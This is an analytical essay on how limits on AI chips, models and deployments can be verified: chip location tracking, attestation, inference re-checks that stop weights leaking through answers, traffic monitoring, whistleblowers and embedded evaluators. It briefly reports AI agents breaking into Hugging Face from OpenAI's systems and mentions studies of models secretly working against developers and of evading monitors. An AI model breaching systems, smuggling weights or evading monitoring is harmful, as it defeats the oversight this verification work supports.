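The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to determine where exported chips are. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the bill would allow site inspections, companies' sworn statements, or location signals from the chips. These methods provide very different levels of assurance, since a sworn statement depends on the honesty of the company being checked. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that location signals were the cheapest of the three.

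The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 as new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster, who co-sponsors it, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but its products make it believable. In late 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an optional program that estimates a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

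Nvidia went further on November 30, 2026. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, it will require some specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use this tool, Fleet Intelligence, and will visit customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small part of the market, since the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 for Chinese buyers alone by May, though none of those had shipped by then. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to customers who ignore it.

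Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by December 1. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were negotiating over adding parts of it to the annual defence bill. Support had grown after allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, had helped supply China with restricted chips.

Even a perfect location check can't switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong country, as Infobae points out. Nor can it stop a customer in China from renting a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such remote access on November 16. It reasoned that buyers could otherwise get round the export limits through data centres in third countries, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia says it supports a law that would give the rule explicit authority, which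 suggests that the legal doubts about the order against Fable 5 remain.

For a model under test, reach means the computers it can contact. An inspector can verify this fairly directly by checking for cables and wireless equipment. If the test environment needs some connection, a device on the line can record the traffic. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to send traffic out of OpenAI's systems, so someone monitoring an independent record of that traffic might have noticed the attack before July 20.

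### Weights

Much of the technical research on verification starts from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way for governments to check that nobody has trained a larger model than the rules allow. In this scheme, chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the developer keeps a record of each training run. An inspector takes a sample of chips and asks the developer to show where each fingerprint belongs in that record. The inspector can then re-run a short piece of the training to check that the record is genuine. The scheme also needs a register of chips, so that nobody can train on chips that inspectors don't know about.

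Inspectors can keep costs down by checking a random sample of chips. If a company secretly uses 5% of its chips for a forbidden run, an inspector who examines 60 random chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one used for the run (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If it uses only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 6%. Sampling is therefore much better suited to detecting large training runs, which need many chips, than to finding a single secret copy of a finished model.

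Hardware attestation, a chip's signed report of what it runs, can also be used to check finished models. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the program, and signs the fingerprint with the key. A verifier who trusts the manufacturer can then confirm, for example, that a hospital's AI service loaded the approved model and its filters.

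Nvidia's recent chips include such functions for confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers did not expect the United States or China to attack it. Baker and colleagues add that a verifier may not trust the chip's supplier. A signed report from one chip also does not show what another chip is running.

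A verifier can also test whether a service runs the model it claims to run. The provider records a sample of prompts, answers and the random numbers used to produce them, and the verifier repeats the calculation with the declared weights. The answers should match, but small rounding differences between chips can change an occasional word. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Roy Rinberg and colleagues, 2025) measures how much variation is normal, so that a verifier can recognise answers that differ by more.

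The check is meant to stop someone who controls a server from smuggling out a model's weights by hiding pieces of them in ordinary answers. In tests on open models with up to 30 billion weights, it reduced the information that could escape this way to less than 0.5%, which would slow a thief down more than 200-fold.

Suppose a token can carry two bytes and a compressed model takes up 1.4 terabytes, like Kimi K3.1 Pro. If all 173 billion tokens a day consisted of smuggled data, the whole model would leak in about four days, although users would notice because the output would be nonsense. Slowing the leak 200-fold would extend it to more than two years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

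The check covers only answers that leave through the monitored service. To monitor answers that leave by other routes, a verifier needs devices on every line out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record fingerprints of all traffic in and out of a group of machines without relying on a processor that both sides trust. It deliberately does not address whether the recorded work was allowed or whether somebody has machines elsewhere.

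Better devices will not make it possible to prove that no hidden copy of an AI model exists. If somebody steals uranium, inspectors can weigh what is left and find some missing, but copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so examining it does not reveal whether it was copied. Inspectors would have to search every disk in the world at the same moment, because a copy could be on any disk they had not searched or be moved to one they had.

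Monitoring can still support a weaker claim, such as that no more than 50 gigabytes have left through any known line since March 1. This claim can be quite convincing if the monitoring began before the developer finished training and inspectors also control which disks leave the building. A regulator would do better to write measurable conditions like this into a permit than to require that "no copies exist," which a company can promise but nobody can check.

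### Inspectors, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as visits to data centres, can often replace them. An inspector can count chips, look at cables and ask an engineer what a machine is doing. A visit proves only what was in that building on that day. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for undeclared data centres using satellite images, heat measurements, customs records and suspicious payments. Governments already use most of these for other purposes.

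A whistleblower may know about a violation that leaves no trace outside the company. Wasil and colleagues point to American securities law, which gives informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. After the bank Merrill Lynch reached a $415 million settlement in 2016, three people who had exposed its misuse of customers' money received $83 million in awards.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a secret deployment and how loyal those people are. If 50 people know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. With five people, it is about 23%. The chance also falls if people expect to lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed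 for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to using embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's first choice, Accenture's AI business Faculty, was not ideal. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

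METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks stronger. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Newer partners get weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, for example.

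On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, whose tasks ITPro describes in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

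The terms fall short of Altman's promise. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the assessments are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also approves many of the assessors' team members. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's description of the terms largely agrees with thezvi's. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

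The most serious gap in verifying limits, identified by thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They do valuable work studying how models behave and how well the safeguards work. But if OpenAI promised to give a model's full cyber abilities to only a small group of testers, none of the assessors would be responsible for checking how many testers had access.

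Some AI companies already give outside evaluators access voluntarily. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Compulsory, continuous evaluation of the most advanced models is among the leading proposals in Congress, according to the Associated Press.

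An evaluator can be much more confident in confirming that a model runs on 1,000 chips than in confirming that it is safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative much beyond the specific settings of the test. This is a practical argument for limits on scale, duration and reach, because verifying them doesn't require predicting how a model will behave.

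### Secrecy and assurance

Checks that reveal more about a company's activities also expose more confidential information. Suppose hospitals may use a model to draft patient letters but not to choose treatments. An auditor who could read every letter would see how the hospitals use the model, but would also see patients' diagnoses. Counting tokens instead would keep the diagnoses private, but it wouldn't show whether a hospital had started using the model to choose treatments.

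The companies' worries are partly legitimate, because an evaluator with full access could take trade secrets to a rival. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* reports that the information a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge its models' risks. Two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5. Both companies dispute parts of this account. METR's right to contest redactions publicly is a good compromise, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

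Cryptography can reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. Harack describes a demonstration by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which each side could inspect a program before it ran on private data from several organisations. Such a program can release only the agreed result. This also protects the verifier's secrets. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a developer who saw the questions could train the model to pass.

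Rival governments would need stronger protection. Harack proposes a neutral data centre that both sides would guard, though nobody has built one for AI. A government would run its computations at home and hand over sealed fingerprints of them. Later it would bring the underlying data to the centre, where a program that both sides had inspected would check that the data matched the fingerprints and that the computations had followed the rules.

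Verification can also give the verifier too much power. Chinese regulators have asked Nvidia whether location features could let the United States into secure systems, and Nvidia denies that they could. Baker and colleagues are particularly wary of tools that can enforce a rule as well as check it, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Verifying limits on the hospital's model probably takes no more than monthly usage counts and a few test accounts. A model that can attack well-defended networks could justify evaluators stationed on site and recording devices on every line.

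### How ready the methods are

| Limit | Method | Who observes what | What it can prove | Readiness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Logs and audits | An auditor compares logs with bills | Use through one provider | Ready | Other providers, private machines |
| Scale | Capacity ceiling | An inspector counts chips | The most that these chips could produce | Ready, given access | Undeclared chips, faster software |
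| Scale | Power measurement | Meters or sensors record electricity use | Roughly how much the chips are working | Coarse version ready, precise version experimental | Hidden work within the margin of error |
| Duration | Test accounts | The regulator sends requests after the deadline | The service refuses these accounts | Ready | Internal use |
| Duration | Expiring licence | A chip checks a signed permission | The chip stops without renewal | Proposed | Unlicensed chips |
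| Duration | Proof of erasure | A verifier overwrites the memory | This memory no longer holds the model | Designed for small devices | Copies elsewhere |
| Reach | Identity check | The provider checks documents | Who opened the account | Ready | Who is using it |
| Reach | Network location | The provider reads the network address | Where a connection appears to start | Ready | VPN users |
| Reach | Chip location | A server times the chip's reply | The chip is within a certain distance | In early use | Remote customers |
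| Weights | Attestation | A chip signs a report of its software | This chip loaded the stated software | Commercial use, doubtful against powerful states | Other chips |
| Weights | Re-running answers | A verifier repeats a sample | The declared model produced the sample | Experimental | Unrecorded use |
| Weights | Monitoring outgoing data | A device records traffic | How much left by this line | Partly experimental | Other lines, disks, earlier copies |
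| All | Inspectors, whistleblowers, evaluators | People see buildings, records and colleagues' work | Specific violations | Ready, but access varies | Whatever the company or state keeps from them |

The main studies appear to disagree about how much of this governments could use today. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that countries could not yet verify an agreement on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. It expects only limited success for AI-enabled weapons even then. Wasil and colleagues describe several methods that governments have long used, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers coarse power monitoring deployable now.

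Much of the disagreement about which limits can be verified comes from different assumptions about who might cheat. Harack and colleagues assume a government that uses AI for secret purposes and can train large models across many small data centres. A national regulator usually deals with a company that has offices, employees and customers to lose. Logs and inspections may be enough for the regulator, but verifying a treaty between the United States and China would require equipment that doesn't exist yet.

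The difference is more substantial over the next few years. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually have six largely independent ways to detect large violations: features built into chips, two kinds of external devices, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. But they give no date, and they expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The 2026 experiments support this caution. Researchers have begun to build the sensors and traffic recorders that Baker and colleagues called for, but the current measurements covered only a few days and could not cleanly separate declared work from the rest. Five years is plausible for counting and locating chips, but looks optimistic for ruling out hidden work on them.

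Deployment is also harder to verify than training. Wasil and colleagues focus on unauthorised training and data centres, and Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A large training run needs thousands of chips, but about 18 chips can hold a copy of the finished Kimi K3.1 Pro model. Inspectors who could find every secret data centre with 5,000 chips would still miss a single rack running one stolen model.
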